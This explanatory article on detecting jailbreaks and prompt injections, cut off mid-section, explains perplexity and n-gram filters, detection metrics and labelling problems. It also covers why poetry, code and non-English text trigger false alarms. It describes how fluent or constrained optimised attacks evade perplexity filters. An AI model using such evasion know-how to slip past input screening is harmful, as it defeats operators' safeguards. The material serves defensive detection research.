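# Distinguishing adversarial inputs to language models from unusual but legitimate text

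## What makes attacks hard to tell from unusual text?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, as do agents, which are programs that read email or browse the web on a user's behalf. An adversarial input is text that someone wrote, or used a computer to search for, to make the model do what its operator or user does not want. Many operators therefore use a detector, a separate system that screens each input and flags suspicious ones. Detectors often rely on surface features, which are properties of a text's wording or format rather than its meaning or purpose. This often fails because attacks can look normal and honest messages can look strange.

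### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare surname or a chemical formula tends to break into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Thank you for your", it puts much of the probability on words such as "help" and "time" and almost none on "trombone".

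These probabilities can be used to measure how unusual a text is with little computation, by averaging the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity, the best-known measure of this kind, rises as text becomes less predictable. The calculation doesn't account for the writer's intent.

### Kinds of adversarial input

Attacks differ in who sends them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack by the system's user a direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get a response the model would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim.

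Researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had wrongly classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the research on attacks, separates the two by whether the instructions come from the user or from external data. Others use "prompt injection" for both, which affects how their results should be read. For example, Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset for training injection detectors that also contains jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play an unrestricted character.

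Attacks also differ in how they are made. People write many of them by hand in ordinary sentences, using role-play or another framing. An optimised suffix is a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. The search keeps whatever tokens make the model more likely to comply, whether or not they form words, so the result usually looks like gibberish. NIST notes that an attacker can constrain the search to keep the text predictable. The same search can produce a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so the method does not determine the type of attack.

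### Form and purpose

Crossing how a text looks with what it is for gives four cells.

| | Legitimate purpose | Adversarial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in form | "What soup can I make with lentils and one onion?" | A jailbreak in fluent prose; a planted instruction that reads like any other line of an email |
| Odd in form | "03:12:44 db2 eth0: link down retry=3 (0x1F)", from a user who wants to know why the server went offline | A request with an optimised suffix; a request in scrambled or encoded text |

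A detector of oddness separates the rows of this table. The task is to separate the columns.

Researchers knew early on that some legitimate text is unusual and some attacks look ordinary, so detecting unusual text is not the same as detecting attacks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some of the ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the machine-generated attacks, and the human-written jailbreaks had perplexity similar to that of regular text.

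Legitimate text can also resemble an attack without being improbable. A programmer who asks how to make a parser ignore whitespace uses a verb that appears in many injections, and Akhi deliberately included such questions in the dataset. *DACE* (2026) calls the wider class "adversarial benign" prompts, which have the structure of a jailbreak attempt but no harmful intent. Developers call such examples hard negatives when they train a detector on them.

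Some false alarms fit neither description. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran detectors on the output of software tools that an agent uses. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave its top score of 1.00 to a harmless confirmation that read "Password updated." No human reader would find that message odd. What counts as odd to a trained detector seems to depend heavily on its training data.

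### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each prompt x a score s(x) and flags the prompt when s(x) is greater than a threshold τ (notation slightly simplified from *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026). The score can be a perplexity, a count of strange characters or a trained classifier's estimate of the probability of an attack. Choosing τ is a separate decision. A common method is to score a calibration set of legitimate texts and pick the value that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceeds.

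Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them attacks, and the detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 (detected attacks) | 20 (missed attacks) | 100 |
| Legitimate inputs | 45 (false positives) | 855 (correct passes) | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it the true-positive rate or recall. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on both the detector and the mix of traffic, and it falls as attacks get rarer.

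A missed attack reaches the model, where it may or may not succeed. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a false positive can be harsher on the user than an unwarranted refusal by the model, because the blocked input never reaches the model, while a user who is refused can sometimes rephrase.

Many papers compress the results into F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

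F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

Alon and Kamfonas used a variant, F2, that gives recall more weight, because they considered a missed threat worse than a rejected honest prompt. The F1 formula leaves out the 855 correct passes, so F1 can be badly misleading. Akhi's test set held 811 attacks and 418 legitimate prompts. On that set, a rule that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 66.0% and an F1 of 79.5%. Akhi's trained classifier got a lower F1, 77.9%, even though it has some ability to tell attacks from legitimate prompts and the rule blocks every legitimate prompt. Shire and Kim found a less extreme case, a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data that still flagged about a third of a set of legitimate, security-related prompts from public sources. They had picked those prompts to provoke errors, so the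 figure does not estimate the false-positive rate on everyday traffic.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen legitimate input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives only a range for it. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one attack and one legitimate input. The 80 flagged attacks must all score above the 855 legitimate inputs that passed, so at least 68,400 pairs (76%) are ranked correctly. The 20 missed attacks must all score below the 45 false positives, so at least 900 pairs (1%) are ranked incorrectly. The ranking of the remaining 23% depends on scores that the table does not show, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

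A high AUROC can also hide poor detection at strict thresholds, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones no operator would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors that ranked attacks well overall but caught few attacks from a particular family when the threshold was strict.

### What counts as an attack

All these measures assume that somebody has already sorted the inputs into attacks and legitimate text. That sorting can go by the sender's intention, by the content requested or by whether the model complied, and the three can come apart:

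| Input | By intention | By content | By compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist asks plainly what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and the model answers | Legitimate | Attack | Attack |
| Someone uses a jailbreak to ask for malware, and the model refuses | Attack | Attack | Legitimate |
| Someone uses the same jailbreak to ask for a pancake recipe, to test the filter, and the model answers | Attack | Legitimate | Legitimate |

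If a detector flags all three inputs, its false positives depend on how an attack is defined, even though its behaviour doesn't change. It has one false positive if the definition is based on intention (the pharmacist), one if it is based on content (the pancakes), and two if it is based on compliance.

Intention is the most natural standard for security. NIST defines a jailbreak by what the attacker intends it to do, and Alon and Kamfonas labelled their prompts by intention, reasoning that malicious users are worth detecting even if they do not succeed at once. But nobody can determine intention from a text with certainty. Akhi generated the prompts artificially and so knew the purpose of each inserted instruction, whereas researchers who collect prompts from the internet have to guess. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier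 dataset had marked as jailbreaks and kept only about 940. They wanted jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, and 1,036 of the prompts they removed were single-purpose role-play stories meant to draw out explicit content. Whether a detector should flag those stories is a question of policy, on which the two datasets in effect differ.

Planted instructions raise the same difficulty. Some attacks in BIPIA, a widely used collection of prompt injections, only ask the model to do something harmless, such as recommend a book. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) excludes these on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. Liu's evaluation, however, counts an injection as an attack even if it only gives the assistant an unrelated task. Both positions seem partly defensible, because the text is harmless but a stranger who can give the assistant tasks has still taken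 some control of it.

Even labelling which texts contain a planted instruction can go wrong. Liu first considered searching each tool output for the attacker's words, but the software reformats text and breaks its lines, so the search misses some injections. Those outputs would be labelled legitimate, and correctly flagging them would count as a false positive. Liu instead ran the same tool calls with and without the planted text and labelled an output as injected if the two outputs differed.

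Labelling inputs by content also changes which ones count as attacks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested detectors on inputs that varied in both harmfulness and use of jailbreak techniques. LLM Guard, a commercially maintained detector, recognised some known jailbreak patterns but flagged none of the plainly worded harmful requests in nine of eleven categories of harm. If harmful content makes a request an attack, LLM Guard missed all of these. If the detector's job is to spot attempts to trick the model, it was right to pass them, because they used no jailbreak techniques.

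Compliance is hard to judge, even though it looks like the most objective standard because it depends only on what happened. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines the standard formally. The attacker transforms a request P that the model would refuse into a new prompt T(P), and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's response to T(P) fulfils the malicious intent of P. According to *AlcaTRAz* (2026), no evaluation standard is generally accepted. Evaluators must also decide how to classify partial answers, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes. Automated judges also make mistakes. The one used for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed.

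Whether a model complies with a prompt depends on the model as well as the text. In the preliminary runs for that leaderboard, attacks succeeded fairly often against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and rarely against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The same prompt could therefore be an attack for one model and legitimate text for another, but a detector that reads only the prompt must give it the same score in both cases. For detectors that block inputs before the model answers, Piet and colleagues settle on a sensible compromise in which the detector should stop every jailbreak that would work and may classify those that would fail either way.

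Some researchers measure detection and compliance separately and then combine them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the share of attacks that work on the model by the share that the detector misses, to get the share that both work and go undetected. That product is correct only if the detector misses successful attacks at the same rate as failed ones, which one would have to check.

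A detector's measured precision can depend heavily on what counts as an attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) examined 461,640 emails that participants in a public challenge wrote to hijack an email assistant, and labelled each one by how far it got. The assistant retrieved about 98% of them. Roughly 10% led it to call a tool, for example to send a message, and 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. A detector that flagged all of these emails would have a precision of 100% if every email intended as an attack counts, about 10% if only those that led to a tool call count, and 0.72% if only those that fully succeeded count.

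## How does a perplexity filter detect an attack?

A perplexity filter is a detector that uses a text's perplexity as its score. Computing perplexity requires no decision about what counts as an attack. The model that supplies the probabilities, called the scoring model, can be different from the model the filter protects, and is often much smaller. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of filters the company distributes, specifies GPT-2-large. In one set-up, it took an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

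### From token probabilities to perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gave it in light of the tokens before it. It is 0 for a token that the model predicted with certainty, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text x made up of n tokens x₁ to xₙ:

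PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. The table shows the calculation for a text of four tokens, and again with a very improbable last token.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Probability, odd ending | Surprisal, odd ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
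| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| Average surprisal | | 1.04 | | 3.00 |
| Perplexity | | 2.8 | | 20 |

A quicker way to calculate perplexity by hand is to multiply the inverses of the n token probabilities and take the nth root. For the first text, 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. For the second, 2 × 4 × 2 × 10,000 = 160,000, and the fourth root is 20. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicted the text about as well as if it had chosen among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 on any text.

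Many programs leave out the first token when they calculate perplexity, because nothing comes before it to predict it from. That is probably why Alon and Kamfonas got no valid perplexity for some one-word chat messages, including "yes", "thanks" and "Continue". An operator needs a separate rule for such messages.

### Why length matters

Lowering the last token's probability from 0.25 to 0.0001 made that token 2,500 times less likely. In a text of n tokens, this change multiplies the perplexity by the nth root of 2,500, which is 7.1 for 4 tokens and only 1.2 for 40.

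Short messages get erratic scores. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 136.60 and that of "This film is goodd" as 1,044.97. One extra letter takes a harmless sentence past 1,000, a threshold that Alon and Kamfonas tested. The same typo in a page-long review would barely change the score.

The averaging also affects attacks. Suppose that a prompt consists of a request with n₁ tokens and perplexity P₁ and an optimised suffix with n₂ tokens and perplexity P₂. For the whole prompt:

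log PPL = (n₁ × log P₁ + n₂ × log P₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The formula is exact if P₂ comes from probabilities that take the request into account, and approximate if the model scores the suffix alone. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that reproduces Alon and Kamfonas's measurements, uses the formula to explain a pattern in their data. In their log-log plot of perplexity against length, the machine-generated attacks fell along a sloping line, with shorter prompts having higher perplexity. The post simulated prompts with a request of about 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of 10, followed by a suffix of about 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. A prompt with exactly those values has a perplexity of about 1,700. With some random variation in the lengths and perplexities, the simulated points nearly coincided with the real ones.

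So the slope seems to come from the averaging, and is weak evidence about how the attacks work. In a larger collection, the post found that prompts with and without a suffix became hard to tell apart as they neared 1,000 tokens. One response is to score a prompt in short windows instead of as a whole.

### The 2023 experiment

Alon and Kamfonas took their legitimate prompts from seven public datasets.

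| Legitimate dataset | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | Instructions for training models |
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | Science and reasoning questions |
| SQuAD-v2 | 11,873 | Questions about a given passage |
| Instructional Code Search | 10,000 | Python coding examples |
| Puffin | 6,994 | Messages from people to GPT-4 |
| SuperGLUE (one subset) | 3,270 | Yes-or-no questions about a passage |
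| DocRED | 998 | Multi-sentence passages |

Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. Most of the rest clustered at low perplexity. These were the automated search's starting prompts, which still had a placeholder instead of a suffix and did not work in Alon and Kamfonas's tests. The filter therefore detected a larger share of the optimised suffixes that did work than of the machine-generated attacks overall.

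Alon and Kamfonas summarised performance with F2, which in terms of detected attacks (TP), missed attacks (FN) and false positives (FP) is:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

The F2 score weighs a missed attack four times as heavily as a false positive. A perplexity threshold of 400 gave an F2 of 83.3%, and a threshold of 1,000 gave 87.2%. Raising the threshold cannot catch more attacks, so the improvement must have come from fewer false positives, which means some legitimate prompts must have had perplexities between 400 and 1,000.

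Training a classifier built from many small decision trees on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens raised F2 to 94.2%. Length helps because a legitimate prompt with very high perplexity is often only a few words long, whereas a machine-generated attack must contain both a request and a suffix. The classifier can therefore pass the short prompt and flag the attack even if their perplexities are equal.

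Some of that gain may not carry over to other attacks. The simulation that closely matched the data used suffixes of nearly constant length, which suggests the classifier partly learned a setting of the program that generated the suffixes. The larger collection in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* also contained longer attacks, whose perplexity fell with length at a different rate.

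The classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in the test set. Alon and Kamfonas's paper is inconsistent about whether it also missed machine-generated ones. The text describes every missed attack as human-written, but the results table lists four missed machine-generated attacks. The F2 score implies about 1 false positive if the table is right and about 17 if the text is. Either number is small, even though the test used only part of the pool of about 175,000 legitimate prompts. Two-thirds of the pool came from Tapir, however, so an error rate over all seven datasets mostly reflects performance on one kind of instruction.

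The classifier could score an F2 of 94.2% while missing every human-written attack because these made up only about one in nineteen of the attacks in the test set. If half the attacks had been human-written, it would have caught only about half of the total. It failed on the human-written attacks because their perplexity overlapped too much with that of legitimate prompts for any threshold to separate them. In the reproduction, most of the human-written jailbreaks had a perplexity between 20 and 60 and none was far above 150, while most of the prompts from SQuAD-v2 lay between 10 and 90.

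### More fluent attacks

The 2023 results apply to suffixes that look like gibberish, but newer search methods often aim for readable text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 attacks from five automated methods with 1,012 legitimate prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of instructions. They chose legitimate prompts whose perplexities had the same distribution as those of attacks from the three methods that best preserve fluency. With six scoring models from 2023 and 2024, the AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity stayed within 0.04 of chance (0.5).

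That result is largely due to the design, since matching two groups on perplexity removes most of the difference that the filter could use to separate them. The filter could still do better than chance on everyday traffic, where most legitimate prompts may well be more predictable than the ones tested here. The experiment does show that legitimate prompts with the same perplexities as fluent attacks are easy to find in public datasets.

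*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks from public sources, and the filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials.

Perplexity filters are still used against gibberish. One of the two filters in NVIDIA's documentation measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either value exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that this catches 49 of 50 optimised attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. However, the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so the filter was guaranteed to catch 49 of them. The false-positive rate is more informative, although NVIDIA warns that it will be significantly higher for code and for languages other than English.

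### Counting word sequences instead

An n-gram filter calculates probabilities from counts instead of taking them from the scoring model. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the simplest version of the filter uses pairs, or bigrams. Its developers count how often each pair occurs in a large collection of real text. The probability that word b follows word a is then the number of times b follows a, divided by the number of times a occurs.

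A pair that never occurs in the collection would get a probability of 0, and any text containing it would have infinite perplexity. Developers avoid this by adding a small amount α to every count. With a vocabulary of V words:

p(b | a) = (count of a followed by b + α) / (count of a + α × V)

Suppose "thank" occurs 10,000 times in the collection, followed 8,000 times by "you" and never by "trombone". With α = 0.01 and V = 50,000, the probability of "you" after "thank" is 8,000.01 / 10,500, or about 0.76. The probability of "trombone" is 0.01 / 10,500, or about one in a million. The filter combines these probabilities using the same perplexity formula as before.

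The developers can then set the threshold so that 99.9% of a calibration set of real text passes, but the pass rate can be lower for particular kinds of text. If code makes up 1% of the set and all the flagged texts are code, the filter flags a tenth of the code.

The main advantage of counting is that people can understand the result. If a bigram filter flags a prompt, its operator can list the pairs that raised the score, look up how often each one occurs and find the documents that contain it. GPT-2 computes its probabilities from more than a hundred million learned numbers, so a low probability is harder to trace to its cause. The counts also stay the same when the operator switches to a new chatbot, so researchers can use one threshold to compare attacks on different models.

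Such lookups have shown that effective optimised attacks tend to rely on pairs that real text lacks or on rare pairs that occur mainly in particular places, such as Reddit posts or code. Pairs that real text lacks are good evidence of an attack, but the rare pairs are much weaker evidence because people who paste code into a chatbot use them too.

The bigram filter checks each word only against the one before it, so a sentence can become nonsense without raising the score as long as each pair of adjacent words is common. Longer n-grams include more context, but most long sequences never occur even in a huge collection of text, which leaves the filter with few counts to use.

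### The score depends on the scoring model

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, including how that model splits the text into tokens. Suppose that two models assign a text the same probability, with a total surprisal of 60 nats, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. The average surprisal per token is 6 nats for the first model and 3 for the second, so the perplexities are about 403 and 20. A threshold of 1,000 chosen for GPT-2 is therefore of little use with another model.

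The scoring model's training data probably matters more. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies perplexity to a different security problem, finding traces of intruders in computer logs. Its scoring model is trained on normal logs and receives earlier log entries as context. The method classifies an entry as an attack if its perplexity, given that context, is above a threshold. A line of timestamps and error codes that has high perplexity under a model trained on web pages can have low perplexity under this one, and a line of Shakespeare would presumably score very high.

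*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* assumes that intruders' activity produces log entries that differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax or order. This is more plausible for one company's logs than for messages to a public chatbot, whose legitimate users may write about anything in any style.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how changing the scoring model affects detection, though it uses perplexity to detect machine-written text rather than attacks. Replacing GPT-Neo with the smaller GPT-2 raised the false-positive rate by 6.1 percentage points and weakened the results, particularly on multilingual text. The paper attributes the multilingual result to GPT-2's heavily English training data. That explanation is likely, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

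A message's perplexity also depends on the text that the scoring model sees before it. "Continue" is odd as the first message of a conversation but normal as a reply to half an essay. Alon and Kamfonas remark that the one-word messages in Puffin make little sense alone but are meaningful in the context of the conversation. A filter that scores each message by itself doesn't use that context.

### Why improbable text need not be harmful

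High perplexity is evidence of an attack only if it is more common among attacks than among legitimate inputs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Writing "high" for a perplexity above the threshold:

odds of attack, given high = odds of attack beforehand × P(high | attack) / P(high | legitimate)

Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks of 2023 had a perplexity above a threshold of 1,000. If 1% of an operator's legitimate traffic also exceeds that threshold (a made-up figure), a flag multiplies the odds that a message is an attack by about 90. None of the human-written jailbreaks in the same experiment exceeded the threshold. If an operator faced only attacks like those, a high perplexity would be evidence that a message was legitimate.

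The scoring model only estimates how likely a text is. How strongly high perplexity suggests an attack also depends on how often an operator's legitimate users send text that scores as high. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. The same model and threshold may therefore give good evidence on a customer-service site and poor evidence in a programming tool.

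Perplexity also tracks meaning poorly. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reversed the meaning but less than doubled the perplexity, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" kept the meaning and made the perplexity nearly eight times as high. In a prompt with an optimised suffix, the harmful part is usually the request, which tends to be short, plain and predictable. The high perplexity comes from the suffix, which may be meaningless.

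The other filter in NVIDIA's documentation divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79, so it tends to flag long, predictable text, the reverse of the usual approach. This makes some sense for human-written jailbreaks, many of which are long passages of fluent role-play. On NVIDIA's data, the filter caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. Some of those false positives were attacks that the dataset had mislabelled, and many others resembled system prompts, the long instructions that operators write for their chatbots. Going by the dataset's labels, any threshold high enough to avoid every false positive would miss every jailbreak, because the highest ratio for a prompt labelled legitimate was 3,418.62 and the highest for a jailbreak was 1,380.55.

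## Why do poetry, technical writing and less common languages score like attacks?

Legitimate text can have high perplexity because nobody could predict its next words, or because the scoring model is poor at predicting that kind of text. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) makes this point about comparisons between languages. If one sentence has a higher surprisal than another, it may contain more information, or the model may simply have predicted it less well. For any kind of text, the average surprisal is exactly the sum of these two parts:

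average surprisal = unpredictability of the text + error of the model

= −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p(x) is the actual frequency of the text x among texts of its kind, q(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives it, and the sums run over all possible texts. No scoring model can reduce the unpredictability of the text, but training on more text of that kind can reduce the model's error, which is zero if its probabilities match the true frequencies and positive otherwise.

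### Verse

Poets often choose words that a prose writer would not, which raises surprisal. *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration* (2024) reports an average GPT-2 surprisal of 10.12 for "a knowledge of the world" and 11.21 for the more lyrical "a just dream with the fire". The lyrical phrase's perplexity is therefore two or three times as high, depending on whether the surprisals use base-2 or natural logarithms. But even the plain phrase would exceed a perplexity threshold of 1,000, probably because it is so short.

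Metaphor also makes poetry less predictable. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) found moderate positive correlations between a word's surprisal and how novel people judged the metaphor to be. Poets also change the usual word order. In "The ploughman homeward plods his weary way", from Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard* (1751), "homeward" comes before the verb, while prose would have "plods homeward". A line break in the middle of a sentence is also improbable at first, but becomes easier to predict after several lines of equal length.

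Metre and rhyme make some words more predictable. Gray's line about the ploughman rhymes with "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day", two lines earlier. After "his weary", the next word should have one syllable and rhyme with "day", which leaves few candidates. But a language model reads tokens, not sounds, so it can use rhyme only if it has learned from its training text which words rhyme. Many poems also lack these patterns. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024), only about half of a random sample of human-written poems had end rhymes, and just under 40% were mainly iambic, the metre of Gray's poem.

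Memorisation probably has the strongest effect. The table shows how two imaginary models would score the first line of the *Elegy*. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token, although a real tokeniser might split "curfew" or "knell". "The" has no score because it is the first word.

| Word | Probability, poem unknown | Surprisal | Probability, poem memorised | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
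| curfew | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| tolls | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| knell | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| of | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| parting | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| day | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average surprisal | | 4.89 | | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | | 132 | | 1.9 |

A model that hasn't memorised the line "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" gives "curfew" a low probability because thousands of nouns can follow "The". It also gives "knell" a low probability because "bell" is a much more likely thing to toll, and "parting" because few people now call dusk "parting day". Only "the" and "of" are easy to predict. A model that has memorised the poem predicts the rest of the line almost perfectly once "curfew" and "tolls" have identified it.

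Large models have memorised many well-known poems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* reports that GPT-4 (2023) had probably memorised 41% of the poems in a selected sample, and that the main predictor of memorisation was whether a poem appeared in anthologies.

In *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs*, Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024) measured what seems to be the same effect on perplexity. They gave MOSS, a Chinese language model with 16 billion parameters, the title and form of each classical Chinese poem, then scored the poem. The poems below are all *qilü*, which have eight lines of seven characters.

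| Poems | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Du Fu (Tang dynasty) | 4.94 |
| Li Shangyin (Tang dynasty) | 5.21 |
| Su Shi (Song dynasty) | 6.33 |
| Poems that experts judged average or worse | 7.66 |
| Acclaimed poems chosen by experts | 8.07 |
| TongGuang school, known for obscure and complex language | 8.51 |
| Zheng Zhen (Qing dynasty) | 8.92 |

Zhao and colleagues think the model's training data probably included the work of Du Fu and Li Shangyin. Later poets may also have borrowed phrases from Du Fu, which would make his lines easier to predict even if the model had never been trained on them. The acclaimed poems had a higher average perplexity than the mediocre ones, which fits the idea that original language raises perplexity. The study compares poems only with other poems, so it doesn't show whether verse is less predictable than prose.

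Famous texts can still have high perplexity. Wu, Moreira and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexing Canon*, measured the perplexity of 9,089 novels with GPT-2 models and found that it tended to be higher for the 745 canonical ones. They link this to a noun-heavy style and a more varied vocabulary. James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* had the highest perplexity and Charles Webb's *The Graduate* the lowest. To check whether memorisation had distorted the scores, they trained a model of GPT-2's size only on news articles, and its scores correlated strongly with those of the ordinary GPT-2 models. A model can presumably memorise a 56-character poem much more easily than a whole novel.

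A perplexity filter is therefore more likely to flag a poem the user has just written than a famous one copied from an anthology.

### Code, formulas, web addresses and logs

Technical text mixes unpredictable strings with highly predictable syntax. If a tokeniser splits a random nine-digit order number into three tokens of three digits, each token is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, so even a perfect model gives the number a perplexity of 1,000. The commit hashes that identify versions of code look like random strings drawn from sixteen characters, and at three characters per token they have a perplexity of 16³ = 4,096. Tracking codes in web addresses and session keys in logs have the same effect. Training the scoring model on more code would not lower the perplexity of these strings, because no model could predict them.

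Syntax lowers the average surprisal. In the programming language Python, a colon is almost certain to follow "for item in basket". A variable's name is also surprising mainly at its first use. If the name has a probability of 0.001 at its first use and 0.3 at each of nine later uses (again invented numbers), its surprisal is 6.9 the first time but averages only 1.8 over all ten. Formulas work similarly, since the author can choose the symbols but must close every bracket, and models have memorised well-known formulas such as E = mc².

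In a long log, each timestamp mostly repeats the one above it and the messages follow a few templates. Pasting the whole file may therefore produce a lower score than pasting only the line with the error.

Alon and Kamfonas found that the legitimate prompts with high perplexity were single words or short phrases from conversations, particularly ones that contained code, mathematical expressions, irregular symbols, misspelt English or words from other languages. Prompts in proper English generally had low perplexity. Because the high-perplexity prompts were both short and unusual, it is hard to tell how much each property contributed. A long, well-formed program might well have lower perplexity than a short piece of code.

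### Other languages and scripts

A clear, simple sentence can have high perplexity if the scoring model was trained on little text in the sentence's language. This is due to model error, which better training data can reduce. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* suggests that imperfect models explain much of the difference in surprisal between languages.

The vocabulary of GPT-2's tokeniser comes from merging sequences of characters that often occur together in mostly English web pages, so many English words are single tokens. A Swahili word is more likely to break into several pieces, and GPT-2 has had little training on which piece follows which, so the perplexity of Swahili text is probably high.

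Text in other scripts can break into even smaller pieces, down to single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. This can make perplexity misleadingly low. A letter of the Devanagari script, used for Hindi, takes up three bytes. Suppose that each byte is a token and that the model gives the three bytes of a letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.03. The first probability is high because nearly all letters in the script begin with the same byte. The probability of the whole letter is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.0081, about the same as if the model had chosen among 123 equally likely letters. But the perplexity per token is the cube root of 123, or only about 5.

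So a filter could pass a Hindi message and flag a Swahili one even if its scoring model predicts both languages equally badly. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* avoids this problem by comparing the total surprisal of the same sentence in different languages, but a filter can't make that comparison because it has only one version of the message.

Some legitimate multilingual prompts have higher perplexity than real attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues took half of their legitimate prompts from a multilingual set of questions, and built versions of their test in which the legitimate prompts had systematically higher perplexity than fluent attacks. They chose the prompts for this purpose, so the test is weak evidence of how common such prompts are.

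### Dialect, second-language writing, misspellings and short messages

Dialects of English raise some of the same difficulties as other languages. A speaker of Scots may write "I dinnae ken" for "I don't know". A model trained mostly on standard English probably splits "dinnae" into pieces and gives "ken" a low probability after it, although the sentence is ordinary to the writer.

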